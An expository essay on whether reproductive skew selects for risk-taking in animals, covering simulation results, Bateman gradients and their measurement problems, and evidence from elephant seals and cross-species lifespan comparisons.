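In most species several males breed, some more than others. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, simulated a range of rules for dividing reproduction, between equal shares and a strict cut-off. Each population stays the same size and starts with equal numbers of two inherited types. Risk-averse animals always receive a payoff of 10, while risk-prone animals receive 5 or 15 with equal chances, unless a run uses a different gamble. The gamble represents a rare decision with large consequences, such as whether a male guards one female or tries to mate with many. All the adults die at the end of each generation, and every newborn gets a parent at random, with odds that depend on the adults' payoffs. Most runs continue until one type has taken over completely, or "fixed".

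Under proportional selection, an animal with twice the payoff has twice the chance of being each newborn's parent. The risk-averse type took over the whole population in 53% to 56% of runs, with no significant difference between populations of 10 and 1,000. Gillespie's formula for two types that differ only in variance fits the simulations well. Randomness in assigning parents gives every animal's number of offspring a variance of about 1, and gambling adds 0.25, so the risk-averse type should take over in 1.25/2.25, or about 56%, of runs.

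The risk-prone type still won almost half the time. A living species has evolved only once, so even if selection had slightly favoured caution throughout its history, we could not be confident that it would be cautious.

Under *truncation selection*, only animals ranked above a cut-off reproduce, and all of them have the same chances. Kolodny and Stern think this is a fair approximation for rhesus macaques, red deer and wild turkeys, in which few males father any young. If the top 10% breed, the 5-or-15 gamble takes over almost at once. Half the population gambles at the start, and half of the gamblers draw 15, so about a quarter of all animals have a payoff of 15. These animals fill all the breeding places, so the next generation consists entirely of gamblers.

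A severe cut-off can also favour caution. Kolodny and Stern tried a gamble that pays 25 one time in ten and 8.33 otherwise. It has the same average (10) and variance (25) as the 5-or-15 gamble. With the top 20% breeding, the risk-averse type fixed in nearly all runs. At the start, 5% of the population are gamblers who drew 25. They take a quarter of the breeding places, and cautious animals with 10 take the rest, because 10 is more than the 8.33 that the other gamblers drew. The gamblers' share falls from 50% to about 25%, then about 12%, and keeps halving.

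Suppose that a fraction T of the animals in a large population breed, and that a gamble has probability p of yielding more than the sure option. While gamblers are rare, their share of the population is multiplied by p/T each generation, so they spread if p is greater than T and decline if p is smaller.

| Gamble against a sure 10 | Chance of the high payoff | Top 5% breed | Top 20% breed | Top 50% breed |
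|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 15 | 50% | Gamble spreads | Gamble spreads | Neither |
| 8.33 or 25 | 10% | Gamble spreads | Sure payoff spreads | Sure payoff spreads |

In the column for the top 20%, both rows have the same reproductive skew and the same mean and variance for the gamble, but selection goes in opposite directions. A biologist therefore could not predict the direction of selection by measuring how unequally males reproduce. At a 50% cut-off the 5-or-15 gamble is exactly neutral, but in Kolodny and Stern's runs, even a chance of the high payoff slightly above or below 50% produced a strong bias in one direction or the other.

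### Smooth curves between the extremes

Few animals face a perfectly sharp cut-off, so Kolodny and Stern also tried smoother rules. In power-weighted selection, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the payoff raised to a power z, which gives a convex curve if z is above 1 and a concave curve if z is below 1. The risk-prone type generally did better on convex curves and the risk-averse type on concave ones, as Jensen's inequality implies.

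The risk-prone type won more reliably in larger populations. At z = 1.26, the 5-or-15 gamble yields about 4% more offspring on average than the sure 10. The risk-prone type fixed in all 10,000 runs with populations of 1,000, in 95.5% of runs with populations of 100, and in only 52.5% with populations of 10. In the smallest populations, one type takes over within a few generations, and random fluctuations over so short a time easily outweigh a 4% advantage.

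Gamblers can lose out even on a strongly convex curve if the jackpot is rare. In one set of runs with populations of 50 and z = 1.5, the gamble yielded 500 about one time in a hundred and 5 otherwise. In a very large population, gamblers would leave almost four times as many offspring as cautious animals, but in the simulations they fixed in only 27% of runs. The population starts with 25 gamblers, and there is a 78% chance that none of them wins the jackpot in the first generation. If none does, their share drops from a half to about a quarter. An animal that did win would be the parent of about 90% of the next generation. Despite this extreme skew, gambling usually died out because the gamblers tended to disappear before any of them won.

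The sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve is the one that Kolodny and Stern consider most realistic. It is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−ξ(x/x_max − β))),

where x_max is the highest payoff in the population, β (beta) is the point at which the curve is steepest, and ξ (xi) sets how steep it is there. When the best gambler has 15, a sure 10 lies at 10/15, or 2/3. With β also at 2/3, the two types do equally well. If β is 0.8 and ξ is 10, the gamble is worth 0.45 on average and the sure payoff 0.21, because a payoff of 10 now falls short of the steep part. If β is 0.5, the sure payoff is worth 0.84 and the gamble 0.58.

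Kolodny and Stern conclude that no S-shaped curve favours risk-taking in general, because under any such curve some gambles do better than the sure payoff and others do worse. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that risk-taking is more likely to spread the closer selection comes to a cut-off that only a few animals pass. The 8.33-or-25 gamble shows that this rule is not always reliable.

### How many gambles a life contains

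The risk-averse type's small advantage under proportional selection shrank as animals gambled more often, because repeated gambles average out. The advantage was marginal at two or four gambles per lifetime, and Kolodny and Stern could not detect it at ten. Ten gambles add a variance of only 0.025 to an animal's relative payoff, so by Gillespie's formula the risk-averse type should win 50.6% of runs, and 5,000 runs are too few to distinguish that from an even chance.

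If nothing else varies, a strict cut-off at the top 10% still selects only gamblers, however small their lead. After a hundred rounds, every cautious animal has exactly 1,000 units, and almost half the gamblers have slightly more.

In nature, males also differ in size, age and health, and these differences outweigh a small lead. Suppose they give males' payoffs a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and the top 10% breed. A rare gambler who takes the 5-or-15 gamble once has a 44% chance of breeding, against 10% for a cautious male. If he takes a hundred such gambles over his life and his payoff is their average, his chance is 10.7%, only 7% higher than the cautious male's.

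The same applies to thresholds that do not depend on rivals. Female vipers and albatrosses, for example, breed only if they are in good enough condition. If a single choice decided whether an animal passed such a threshold, selection on risk would be extremely strong. Any type whose guaranteed payoff fell below the threshold would disappear in one generation. But Kolodny and Stern point out in their paper's supplement that body size usually results from dozens to thousands of meals, over which cautious and risk-prone foragers end up with nearly the same total. They expect strong selection on rare decisions, such as the choice of a mate or a breeding site, and seek a different explanation for how animals choose between feeding places.

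Their simulated animals also cannot respond to their own results. A real animal can stop gambling once it is ahead, as a man does in Rubin and Paul's model once he finds a mate. Roos and Nau simulated evolution among agents that make a sequence of safe and risky choices. They suspect that choosing in sequence helps explain why people do not simply maximise expected value.

### When skew does and does not select for gambling

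These results give a fairly specific test for species in which one male in each group breeds. In groups of ten males where the cautious ones all have about the same payoff, gambling can spread from rarity if it lifts a male above that payoff more than 10% of the time. If it does so more than about 23% of the time, gamblers replace cautious males entirely. Between those figures, the two coexist. Below 10%, gambling dies out, even though nine in ten males leave no offspring.

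The test assumes that males start out level. Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, studied what happens when they do not. In his model, people with different amounts of wealth can take fair gambles before they compete for ranked rewards, such as status or marriage partners. The incentive to gamble depends on how quickly the reward rises with wealth, which is

S′(z) = g(z) / h(S(z)).

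Here g(z) measures how closely rivals are bunched around wealth z, and h measures how closely the rewards are bunched at the corresponding rank. If rivals are nearly equal, a small gain moves a person past many of them, and if the rewards are far apart, each place gained is worth a lot. Hopkins finds that risk-taking rises with inequality in the rewards but falls with inequality in starting wealth. The contestants in his model calculate their best choice rather than evolve, but the same reasoning applies to inherited behaviour. Among male elephant seals of nearly equal size, the chance of winning a harem would be a strong reason to gamble. A male half the weight of the harem holder faces the same skew, but he gains nothing from a gamble that still leaves him well short of winning.

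Gambling can also evolve without reproductive skew. Staab (2020), in *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games*, considers pairs that do well only if one animal leads and the other defers. Suppose the leader gets 3 and the follower 1, while two leaders or two followers get nothing. Identical animals have no way to settle who leads, so in the stable outcome each tries to lead three times in four, and they average 0.75. If they first gamble with their food, the one with more can lead, and they average 2. Gambling can therefore be stable even though fitness is a concave function of food, because it creates a visible difference that prevents conflict. If rivals can detect small differences, small gambles are enough, so this is not a reason to expect animals to stake their lives.

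Skew selects for gambling only if the outcome of the gamble changes a male's rank among the rivals he actually meets, and does so more often than breeding places become available. He must also gamble few enough times that the results do not average out. Skew meets none of these conditions when it arises because the same large males win every year or because females happen to come ashore in one place.

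## What reproductive skew and Bateman gradients measure

Whether selection favors risk-taking depends on how an animal's number of offspring changes with the payoff it receives, which biologists can seldom observe in the wild. They can count offspring and, with more effort, mates. From these counts they calculate reproductive skew, which is how unequally the animals reproduce, and the Bateman gradient, which is how many more young an animal with an extra mate tends to have. Both can be high in a population where risk-taking brings no advantage. Both are also usually higher for males than for females, but this difference alone does not show that selection has made males the greater risk-takers, although many people take it as evidence.

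### Bateman's fruit flies

In 1948 the geneticist Angus John Bateman published an experiment on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. He kept three or five males in a bottle with as many females for three or four days, and later counted their offspring. Each fly carried one copy of a dominant mutation that no other fly in its bottle had, with an obvious effect such as curled wings. A parent passes such a mutation to half its young, so a quarter of all offspring should have shown both parents' mutations. Bateman did not record matings directly, but used these offspring to work out which flies had mated with each other.

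Bateman reached three conclusions, which biologists now call Bateman's principles. Males varied more than females in their number of offspring and in their number of mates, and offspring increased more steeply with mates in males than in females. He regarded this steeper increase as the cause of competition among males and attributed it to the difference between eggs and sperm. Eggs take more resources to make than sperm, so the number of eggs a female can produce limits her offspring, while a male can have more offspring by finding more females.

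Few biologists cited Bateman's paper until Robert Trivers built on it in his 1972 theory of parental investment. Snyder and Gowaty (2007), in *A Reappraisal of Bateman's Classic Study of Intrasexual Selection*, report 15 citations before the rise of sociobiology and nearly a thousand afterwards.

### The three measures

Each of Bateman's principles now has a standard measure. If M is an individual's number of mates and T its number of offspring, then for the members of one sex

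opportunity for selection: I = Var(T) / (mean of T)²

opportunity for sexual selection: I_s = Var(M) / (mean of M)²

Bateman gradient: β = Cov(M, T) / Var(M).

The first measures inequality in number of offspring, and the second in number of mates. The third is the slope of the best-fit straight line on a plot of offspring against mates. The table gives all three for two made-up groups of five males with the same average numbers of mates and offspring.

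| | Group A: mates | Group A: young | Group B: mates | Group B: young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Male 2 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 90 |
| Male 3 | 1 | 60 | 2 | 110 |
| Male 4 | 2 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Male 5 | 6 | 300 | 3 | 150 |
| Opportunity (I_s for mates, I for young) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bateman gradient | 50 young per mate | | 50 young per mate | |

Reproduction is more than ten times as unequal in group A, yet the gradient is the same.

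To compare species, biologists first divide each individual's numbers by the group average. The gradient in both groups then becomes 50 × 2/100 = 1, which means that a male with 10% more mates than average tends to have 10% more young. In these units, the measures are connected by

I = β² × I_s + remainder,

where the remainder is variation in offspring that the straight line does not account for, such as differences in the fertility of mates. In group A this gives 1² × 1.100 + 0.004 = 1.104. Strong skew can therefore come from a steep gradient, from an unequal division of mates, or from differences among males with equally many mates.

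I is an upper limit on the strength of selection. Suppose we average the males' weights, counting each male once for every offspring he has. The difference between this figure and the plain average, in standard deviations of weight, is

r × √I,

where r is the correlation between weight and number of offspring. In group A, √I is 1.05. If r is 0.2, selection shifts the average weight by 0.21 standard deviations, and if heavy males do no better than light ones, it does not shift it at all, however strong the skew. The geneticist Adam Jones proposed a similar limit, β√I_s, for traits that affect offspring only through the number of mates.

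### The failed repetition and the replies

Bateman's method works only if offspring with both parents' marks survive as well as the others. Seven of his ten mutations gave reason to doubt this, because they killed any fly that inherited two copies. Gowaty, Kim and Anderson (2012), in *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study*, repeated the experiment with 46 groups of flies. Of the 8,093 offspring, only 15% had both parents' marks, far below the expected 25%. Fathers' marks appeared on 3,646 offspring and mothers' marks on only 3,350, although every fly has one father and one mother. Some flies that had bred also appeared to have no mates, including fifteen males with 245 marked offspring between them.

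Gowaty and colleagues then bred flies in isolated pairs, where no competition for mates was possible. Doubly marked offspring were still too rare, at about 20%, probably because many had died before anyone could count them. The repetition showed that Bateman's method miscounts mates and so cannot reliably test his second and third claims, but it did not establish that sexual selection was absent.

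In 2011 the historian of science Thierry Hoquet found Bateman's handwritten notes in the archive of the John Innes Institute in Norwich. In *Bateman's Data* (2020), Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty checked each of the 65 groups of flies in the notes and found that 27 (41.5%) had the wrong proportions of marked offspring. They found no sex difference in the Bateman gradient in any of the other 38 groups. They also found no sex difference in the variance in number of mates in 37 of those groups, or in the variance in number of offspring in 34.

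These results are weaker evidence against Bateman than they seem, because each group contained only three or five flies of each sex. With three of each, a standard F-test at the 5% level detects a difference in variance only if one variance is at least 39 times the other. Testing each group separately could easily miss a large difference present in every group.

Newer experiments avoid the problem by recording matings directly. In *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection*, McDonald, Edmunds and colleagues (2025) watched 82 groups of eight fruit flies for four hours a day over three days. One male in each group carried a gene that gave his daughters red eyes, so the team could count them. Having more mates was associated with having more offspring in males but not in females. *The logic of conventional and reversed Bateman gradients* (2024) defends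 Bateman by noting that many later experiments support his general picture, even though his method was faulty.

Bateman's principles also held in red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, but the usual methods greatly exaggerated their strength. In *The measure and significance of Bateman's principles*, Collet, Dean and colleagues (2014) watched 13 groups of three males and four females for ten days each and identified the parents of 254 embryos. Of the pairs that mated, 29% produced no embryos together. Most studies infer matings from parentage and would have missed these pairs. That method gave a male gradient of 4.2 embryos per mate. Counting all the observed matings lowered it to 2.8, and also allowing for the fertility of each male's mates and his share of their embryos lowered it to 1.7. Males with many mates also fathered a larger share of each female's clutch, apparently because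 dominant males could mate with the same female repeatedly.

Inferring mates from offspring causes even more trouble when females have few young at a time. A female elephant seal bears one pup a year. If biologists count only the mothers of a male's pups as his mates, he is counted as having as many mates as pups in any season, so the gradient is one pup per mate by definition.

### Differences between the sexes across species

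Janicke, Häderer and colleagues (2016) ran the largest test of all three principles, a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 66 species, in *Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom*. They left out Bateman's own study because of its flaws. Positive effect sizes mean higher values in males.

| Measure | Estimates | Effect size (standard error) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection | 81 | 0.432 (0.188) | About 2.4 times as high in males |
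| Opportunity for sexual selection | 88 | 0.151 (0.156) | About 1.4 times as high in males, but consistent with no difference |
| Bateman gradient | 76 | 0.344 (0.162) | Steeper in males by about a third of a standard deviation |

The first two effect sizes are logarithms of the ratio between male and female coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The opportunity is the square of this coefficient, so the first male-to-female ratio of opportunities is e^(2 × 0.432), or about 2.4 (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 5). Bateman's first and third principles therefore hold on average, although the size of the sex difference is quite uncertain. The second principle does not clearly hold.

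The sex differences were larger in species where only females care for the young. Patterns of parental care explained 15% to 32% of the variation among estimates, depending on the measure. Janicke and colleagues think their averages may understate the typical difference, because biologists like to test Bateman's principles on species with reversed sex roles, such as pipefish, in which males carry the eggs.

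It is less clear that the difference between eggs and sperm is the cause. Lehtonen (2022), in *Bateman gradients from first principles*, showed mathematically that a difference in the number of eggs and sperm is enough to make the male gradient steeper, although a severe shortage of sperm or eggs can remove or reverse the effect. Mokos, Scheuring and colleagues (2021), in *Degree of anisogamy is unrelated to the intensity of sexual selection*, looked for the effect in 64 species, nearly all from the 2016 meta-analysis. They found that species with a greater difference between egg and sperm size did not reliably have greater sex differences in the Bateman measures. However, they had complete data for at most 24 species in any comparison and estimated the missing values for the rest, so they could have missed a modest effect.

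Females often have positive gradients too. In *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry*, Fromonteil, Marie-Orleach and colleagues (2023) combined 120 estimates from 77 species and found an average correlation of 0.38 between females' numbers of mates and offspring. The average was 0.50 in studies that inferred matings from parentage, but only 0.23 in studies that observed them. The correlation was stronger in species where more females had several mates. Fromonteil and colleagues infer that females mate repeatedly at least partly because they benefit from it.

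In individual species, fertility may affect the number of mates rather than the reverse. Among the junglefowl, females with more mates had more embryos. To test whether the extra mates were the cause, Collet and colleagues had 13 hens mate three times with one male and, in a separate trial, once with each of three males. The hens laid about as many eggs either way, so it is more likely that fertile hens attract more males. Any trait that affects both the number of mates and the number of offspring can distort the gradient. Sanghvi, Henshaw and colleagues (2025) found this when they simulated nine such cases for males in *Diagnosing confounded Bateman gradients*.

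### How luck creates skew

Even if all males were identical, some would get more mates than others. William Sutherland showed in 1985 that chance could explain Bateman's results, as Hoquet and colleagues recount. Snyder and Gowaty also found that the variances in Bateman's data were close to what random mating would produce.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that K matings, each with a different female, fall at random on n males, and that every male has the same chance each time. The number per male has a mean of K/n and a variance of (K/n)(1 − 1/n). Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives an expected opportunity for sexual selection of

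(n − 1) / K.

McDonald and colleagues observed groups of fruit flies with six males and two females, four of each, or three males and five females. If every female mated once with a random male, the formula would give 2.5, 0.75 and 0.4 for these groups, respectively. The scarcer females are, the more unequally matings are distributed among males by chance, even without competition between males.

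In the real flies, the opportunity for selection on males was 2.6 in groups with a surplus of males, 1.6 in equal groups and 0.8 in groups with a surplus of females. To see how much of the inequality in mates was due to chance, McDonald and colleagues reassigned the observed matings at random within each group, 10,000 times. In all three types of group, males varied no more in their number of mates than they did after random reassignment. Females varied less than expected by chance, perhaps because a female that has just mated usually refuses other males for a while. The team had raised all the flies under standard conditions, so the males may have been more alike than wild ones, which would increase the share of the inequality due to chance.

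In the same experiment, the male gradient was positive and did not change detectably with the sex ratio. The two results are compatible, since chance can determine which males get mates even when each additional mate brings a male more young. McDonald and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 58 species, where the sex ratio predicted how unequally mates were distributed among males but not how many more young a male had with each additional mate.

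Luck produces much more skew when males gain mates in batches. Among the Kerguelen elephant seals, a fifth of the 74 sampled males sired four-fifths of the 540 pups matched to a father, and the opportunity for selection was at least 2.2. If each pup had gone to a random male independently of the others, the expected opportunity for selection would be 73/540, or about 0.14, so luck of this kind cannot explain the skew. But if the pups had come from twenty harems of 27 females, and each harem had gone to a random male, the expected value would be 73/20, or about 3.7. Real males fight for harems, but we could not tell from the amount of skew alone whether they had won by strength or by luck.

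Biologists can separate luck from inheritance by comparing relatives. In *Stronger net selection on males across animals*, Winkler and colleagues (2021) compiled 101 paired estimates of total and genetic variation in males and females from 26 species. Males had more of both kinds of variation in reproductive success than females did. These differences appeared in polygamous species but not in socially monogamous ones, although monogamy had evolved independently only three times in the sample. Variation in lifespan did not differ consistently between the sexes, but males could still die younger on average.

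Total variation in reproductive success poorly predicted genetic variation in reproductive success. It explained 3% of the differences in genetic variation among estimates for males and 1% for females, or 7% and 13% after correcting for shared ancestry. For lifespan, total variation explained about 30% in both sexes before that correction. A species with extreme skew may therefore have little inherited variation in reproductive success for selection to act on.

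### Why a steep gradient does not favour gambling

A steep Bateman gradient alone gives a male no reason to prefer a more variable number of mates, as long as each additional mate adds the same number of young. Suppose each mate adds 50 young. A male who is sure of two mates can expect 100 young. A male with an even chance of none or four can also expect 100, the average of 0 and 200. If each mate added 500 young, both males could expect 1,000. In a small population, the variance in offspring would even count slightly against the more variable option.

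A steep gradient can, however, make it worth accepting more danger. Let V be the number of young that an animal can expect if it plays safe, b the number that an extra mate would add, and d the chance that it dies in the attempt before it breeds. If every survivor gets the extra mate, the attempt raises the expected number of young when

(1 − d)(V + b) > V, or d < b / (V + b).

A male who can expect 100 young (V = 100) and would gain 50 more from another mate (b = 50) should accept up to a 33% chance of death to get that mate. A female who can also expect 100 young, but would gain only five from another mate, should accept no more than 4.8%. The male will look much bolder, even though neither animal has any preference for variation in the number of young.

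The limit depends on how steep the Bateman gradient is relative to the number of young an animal can expect without taking the risk. If each mate added 100 young instead of 50, a male who could expect two mates by avoiding the risk would have 200 young to lose instead of 100, and the limit would still be 33%. The comparison with the female depends on her having most of her young whether or not she finds another mate.

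The Bateman gradient is the slope of a straight line, but the true relation between mates and offspring may be curved. Fromonteil and colleagues point out that an animal with no mates has no young, the first mate brings a large gain, and later mates may add little or even do harm. Suppose a female would have no young without a mate, 100 with one mate and 110 with two. She would have 100 young with one certain mate but an average of only 55 with an even chance of none or two, so she should strongly avoid gambling on her number of mates. Yet in a sample with equal numbers of females with zero, one and two mates, the gradient would be fairly high, at 55 young per mate. Among females with at least one mate, it would be only 10.

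In junglefowl, Collet and colleagues found a similar curve for females, peaking at 2.3 mates. They detected no significant curvature for males, but each group had only four females, so the study could not show what happens when a male has dozens of mates. At some point his sperm will run short, which bends the curve downwards and makes risk-taking less advantageous.

### The curve from size or rank to mates

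If the relation between mates and offspring is roughly straight for males, any advantage of gambling has to come from the step before it, in which size, rank or effort wins mates. If m(x) is the number of mates that a payoff x brings, and each mate adds b young, then

w(x) = b × m(x), and so w″(x) = b × m″(x).

The second derivative, w″, is positive where the fitness function is convex and negative where it is concave. The gradient b multiplies the curvature, but it cannot turn a concave curve into a convex one.

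The males in group A show how little we can learn about this step from the Bateman measures. The next table leaves their numbers of mates and young unchanged and gives three possible sets of weights, in tonnes. In each case, male 4 can keep his weight, which brings him two mates and 100 young, or take a gamble with equal chances of making him lighter or heavier. The other males' weights stay the same, and straight lines connect the points on each curve.

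| | Mates | Weight, straight curve | Weight, convex curve | Weight, concave curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Males 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Male 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Male 5 | 6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Male 4's gamble | | 1.5 or 2.5 | 2.0 or 4.0 | 1.2 or 1.8 |
| His average young if he gambles | | 100 | 175 | 90 |

The opportunity for selection, the opportunity for sexual selection and the Bateman gradient are identical in all three cases. But if male 4 gambles, he has the same number of young in the first case, 75 more in the second and 10 fewer in the third.

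None of the studies described above measured this curve. Biologists would have to record each male's size, rank or effort along with his number of mates, and test whether the number of mates rises faster at the top of the range than in the middle. McDonald and colleagues call for studies that measure selection on males' traits alongside skew. Even a clearly convex curve could mislead, because the largest males may also be the oldest or healthiest. A smaller male who gained weight through a lucky gamble would not gain those advantages, and might win fewer mates than the curve predicts.

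## Whether animals in highly skewed mating systems take more risks

Males in highly skewed species often accept more danger than females. Whether they also prefer options with more variable outcomes is much less clear, because few experiments have tested it. Most of the field evidence concerns danger, because biologists can count deaths far more easily than they can measure how variable an animal's options are.

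### Skew among northern elephant seals

Northern elephant seals at Año Nuevo, a colony on the Californian coast, have some of the most unequal mating success on record. Le Boeuf and Laws (1994), in *Elephant Seals*, report that as few as 5 of 180 males accounted for up to 92% of the copulations observed in a season. They also report that only 19 of 91 male pups reached breeding age. Over their lifetimes, three of the 19 inseminated an estimated 121, 97 and 63 females, another five inseminated 69 between them, and the other 11 never mated.

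Early death accounts for most of this inequality. Assuming the five less successful breeders had equal shares, the opportunity for sexual selection is about 20 across all 91 pups but only about 3.5 among the 19 that grew up. A pup that starves on its first trip to sea never competes for a mate, but it adds as much to the lifetime skew as an adult that loses every fight.

Copulations are also an imperfect measure of how many pups a male fathers. In an early genetic study of ten harems on one beach, the top males fathered fewer pups than their share of copulations implied. *Genomics of post-bottleneck recovery in the northern elephant seal* reports a retest of four of these harems, in which only one top male fathered significantly fewer pups than expected. He had two non-functional copies of four of the five genes linked to male fertility, so he may have lost pups because of poor sperm rather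 than competition from rivals.

Females also differ greatly in lifetime success. According to UC Santa Cruz (2019), 6% of females produced 55% of the pups. Burney Le Boeuf, who has studied the colony for decades, attributes the success of these "supermoms" simply to living longer than other females and breeding as often as possible. High skew alone is therefore not evidence that animals are prone to taking risks.

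### Where males and females feed

Elephant seals fast while they breed, so a male's size and stamina on the beach depend on what he has eaten at sea. In *Trade-offs between foraging reward and mortality risk drive sex-specific foraging strategies*, Kienle, Friedlaender and colleagues (2022) tracked 39 adult males and 178 adult females from Año Nuevo between 2006 and 2015. They glued satellite transmitters and dive recorders to the seals and estimated how much mass and energy each one gained at sea.

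The males travelled to the continental shelf and often fed on the seafloor. The females fed in the open ocean, mostly on fish and squid at depths of about 500 to 600 metres.

| Average per trip | Males | Females after breeding | Females after moulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of trip | About 126 days | 76 days | 220 days |
| Distance of feeding places from shelf edge | 34 km | 478 km | 621 km |
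| Mass gained | 458 kg | 76 kg | 233 kg |
| Mass gained relative to starting mass | 44% | 23% | 84% |
| Energy gained per day at sea | 67 megajoules | 18 megajoules | 17 megajoules |

The males gained far more weight than the females, but they were also three to four times as heavy at departure. On the longer trip, females gained more in proportion to their size, partly because their figure includes the newborn pup's weight.

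The transmitters of 71 seals stopped working at sea. Kienle and colleagues attributed 32 of these cases to equipment failure, based on the quality of the last signals and later sightings of the seals. They presumed the other 39 seals (17 males and 22 females) dead. From these numbers they estimated a 45% chance of dying on a trip for males (95% confidence interval 29% to 61%) and 12% for females (8% to 17%). By these estimates, males were 3.75 times as likely to die as females. Kienle and colleagues describe them as six times more likely to die, but six is the ratio of the odds (0.45/0.55 to 0.12/0.88).

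Even a 45% death rate looks too high for a typical trip. Males make two trips a year, so at that rate fewer than one in a hundred would survive four years, yet Le Boeuf and Laws describe a male who held the top position in a large harem for four years running. At 29%, the lower end of the interval, about 6% would survive that long. The sample of males was small, and the team may have counted some as dead that had moved to other colonies, although it received reports of sightings elsewhere.

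Predators are the most likely cause of the difference. White sharks and killer whales hunt near the coast, and about 12 of the 17 males disappeared within 30 km of the shelf edge, compared with about two of the 22 females. Starvation is less likely, because the seals that died had not been in noticeably worse condition than the survivors. Fighting on the beach is also an unlikely cause, at least in the southern species, where *Extreme polygyny results in intersex differences in age-dependent survival* reports that fights are rarely fatal and that most deaths happen at sea. Males of that species make up half of newborn pups but only 36% of adults.

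This evidence all concerns danger. A male that feeds in safer water and stays too small to win a harem can expect almost no pups, so almost any danger is worth accepting. A female can have a pup nearly every year without going near the shelf, so she has much more to lose. The two sexes could behave as differently as Kienle and colleagues found even if neither had any preference about how variable its outcomes were.

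The study gives only a hint about whether males prefer more variable gains. The standard deviation of mass gain was 48% of the average among males, 41% among females on the short trip and 23% among females on the long one. But these figures measure differences between seals, some of which were larger or better hunters than others, so we can't use them to work out how uncertain any one male's catch was. To test for a preference, biologists would need to find two feeding areas with the same average gain and the same danger but different variability, and see which the males chose.

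Similarly, *Sex, body size, and boldness shape the seasonal foraging habitat selection* found that male southern elephant seals mostly chose richer but more dangerous coastal waters, while females chose the safer, poorer open ocean. Being larger does not fully explain the males' choice, because *Inter‐ and intrasex habitat partitioning in the highly dimorphic southern elephant seal* reports that males and females of similar size still used different habitats. Young males may go where food is richest because they still have to grow.

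Breeding itself is dangerous for male elephant seals. Clinton and Le Boeuf (1993), in *Sexual Selection's Effects on Male Life History*, followed tagged northern elephant seals and found that male mortality rose between the ages of six and ten, when males first breed. Among first-time breeders, those that mated more were less likely to survive afterwards. Older males showed no such pattern, perhaps because only the strongest were still alive. Le Boeuf (1974), in *Male-male Competition and Reproductive Success in Elephant Seals*, had found that successful males died within a year or two of their peak, but old age may explain part of that, since males seldom live past fourteen.

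### Mating systems and survival across species

Testing whether skew leads males into danger requires comparing species. If skew has this effect, males should die younger relative to females in species where males compete for several mates than in monogamous species. Two large comparisons of mammals gave different results.

Lemaître, Ronget and colleagues (2020), in *Sex differences in adult lifespan and aging rates of mortality*, compiled data on 134 wild populations from 101 species. Females' median adult lifespan was on average 18.6% longer than males', compared with 7.8% in humans. But this sex difference did not depend detectably on the mating system, and it was only weakly related to how much larger males were than females. They concluded that local conditions mattered more than sexual selection.

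Some of the same researchers later used zoo records, which cover many more species. Staerk, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual selection drives sex difference in adult life expectancy across mammals*, compared the average age at death of adult males and females in 528 mammal and 648 bird species. In non-monogamous mammals, adult life expectancy was 15% shorter for males than for females. In monogamous mammals, there was no clear difference.

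The earlier null result is weak evidence against an effect of mating system because, as Staerk and colleagues point out, only six of the species in that analysis were monogamous and nearly half were ruminants. Their own data on 69 mammal and 41 bird species in the wild pointed in the same direction as the zoo data, although less conclusively.

The effect is probably smaller than the raw figures suggest. When Staerk and colleagues analysed mammals and birds together and allowed for body size and shared ancestry, monogamy shifted the sex gap in adult life expectancy by about six percentage points in favour of males, compared with a raw difference of sixteen points among mammals. Species with larger males also had a larger female advantage. Large males are often a product of competition for mates, so holding size constant removes part of the effect of sexual selection.

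Both comparisons measure survival, which is a poor guide to an animal's choices. Zoo animals do not have to avoid predators while searching for food, and their keepers treat their injuries and illnesses. Yet in the mammal species for which Staerk and colleagues had both zoo and wild data, females outlived males by about 13% in zoos and about 19% in the wild. Behaviour may account for some of the extra gap in the wild, but so may hard winters, disease and hunting.

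### Why males may die younger without choosing danger

One rival explanation is genetic. Male mammals have one X chromosome and one Y, so they have no second copy of the X to mask a harmful mutation on it. In birds, females are the sex with two different chromosomes, Z and W. If unmatched chromosomes shorten life, males should die younger in mammals and females should die younger in birds. Staerk and colleagues found this pattern on average, with females living 12% longer than males across mammals in zoos and males living 5% longer than females across birds.

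Sex chromosomes cannot be the whole explanation. There was strong evidence that males lived longer in 28 of the mammal species, including wolves, and that females lived longer in 26 of the bird species. Among hawks, eagles and vultures, females generally lived longer. Sex chromosomes also cannot explain why the lifespan gap between the sexes varies so much among mammals with the same XY system, or among populations of one species. *Sex gap in aging and longevity* gives the example of bighorn sheep, in which the gap ranges from almost nothing to several years. Lemaître and colleagues trace much of this variation to resources. Males lived almost as long as females on the National Bison Range, where food is reliably available, but had much shorter lives than females at Ram Mountain, where winters are severe.

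Growth is another possible explanation. A male with a body built for fighting needs a lot of food to grow and maintain it, and he is likely to suffer first when food is short. Androgens, the hormones that promote the growth of many male traits, can also weaken some immune defences. A male could suffer these harms without ever choosing the more dangerous of two options. They would still result from competition for mates, but they would not be evidence of his attitude to risk.

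Staerk and colleagues found that, in zoos, the female advantage in lifespan was larger in species where females alone cared for the young, even though pregnancy, producing milk and caring for young might be expected to shorten females' lives. These species tend to be polygynous, so competition among males may be the cause. Alternatively, selection may favour longer life in a parent whose young depend on her. If so, some of the gap reflects caution in females rather than recklessness in males.

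### What animals choose

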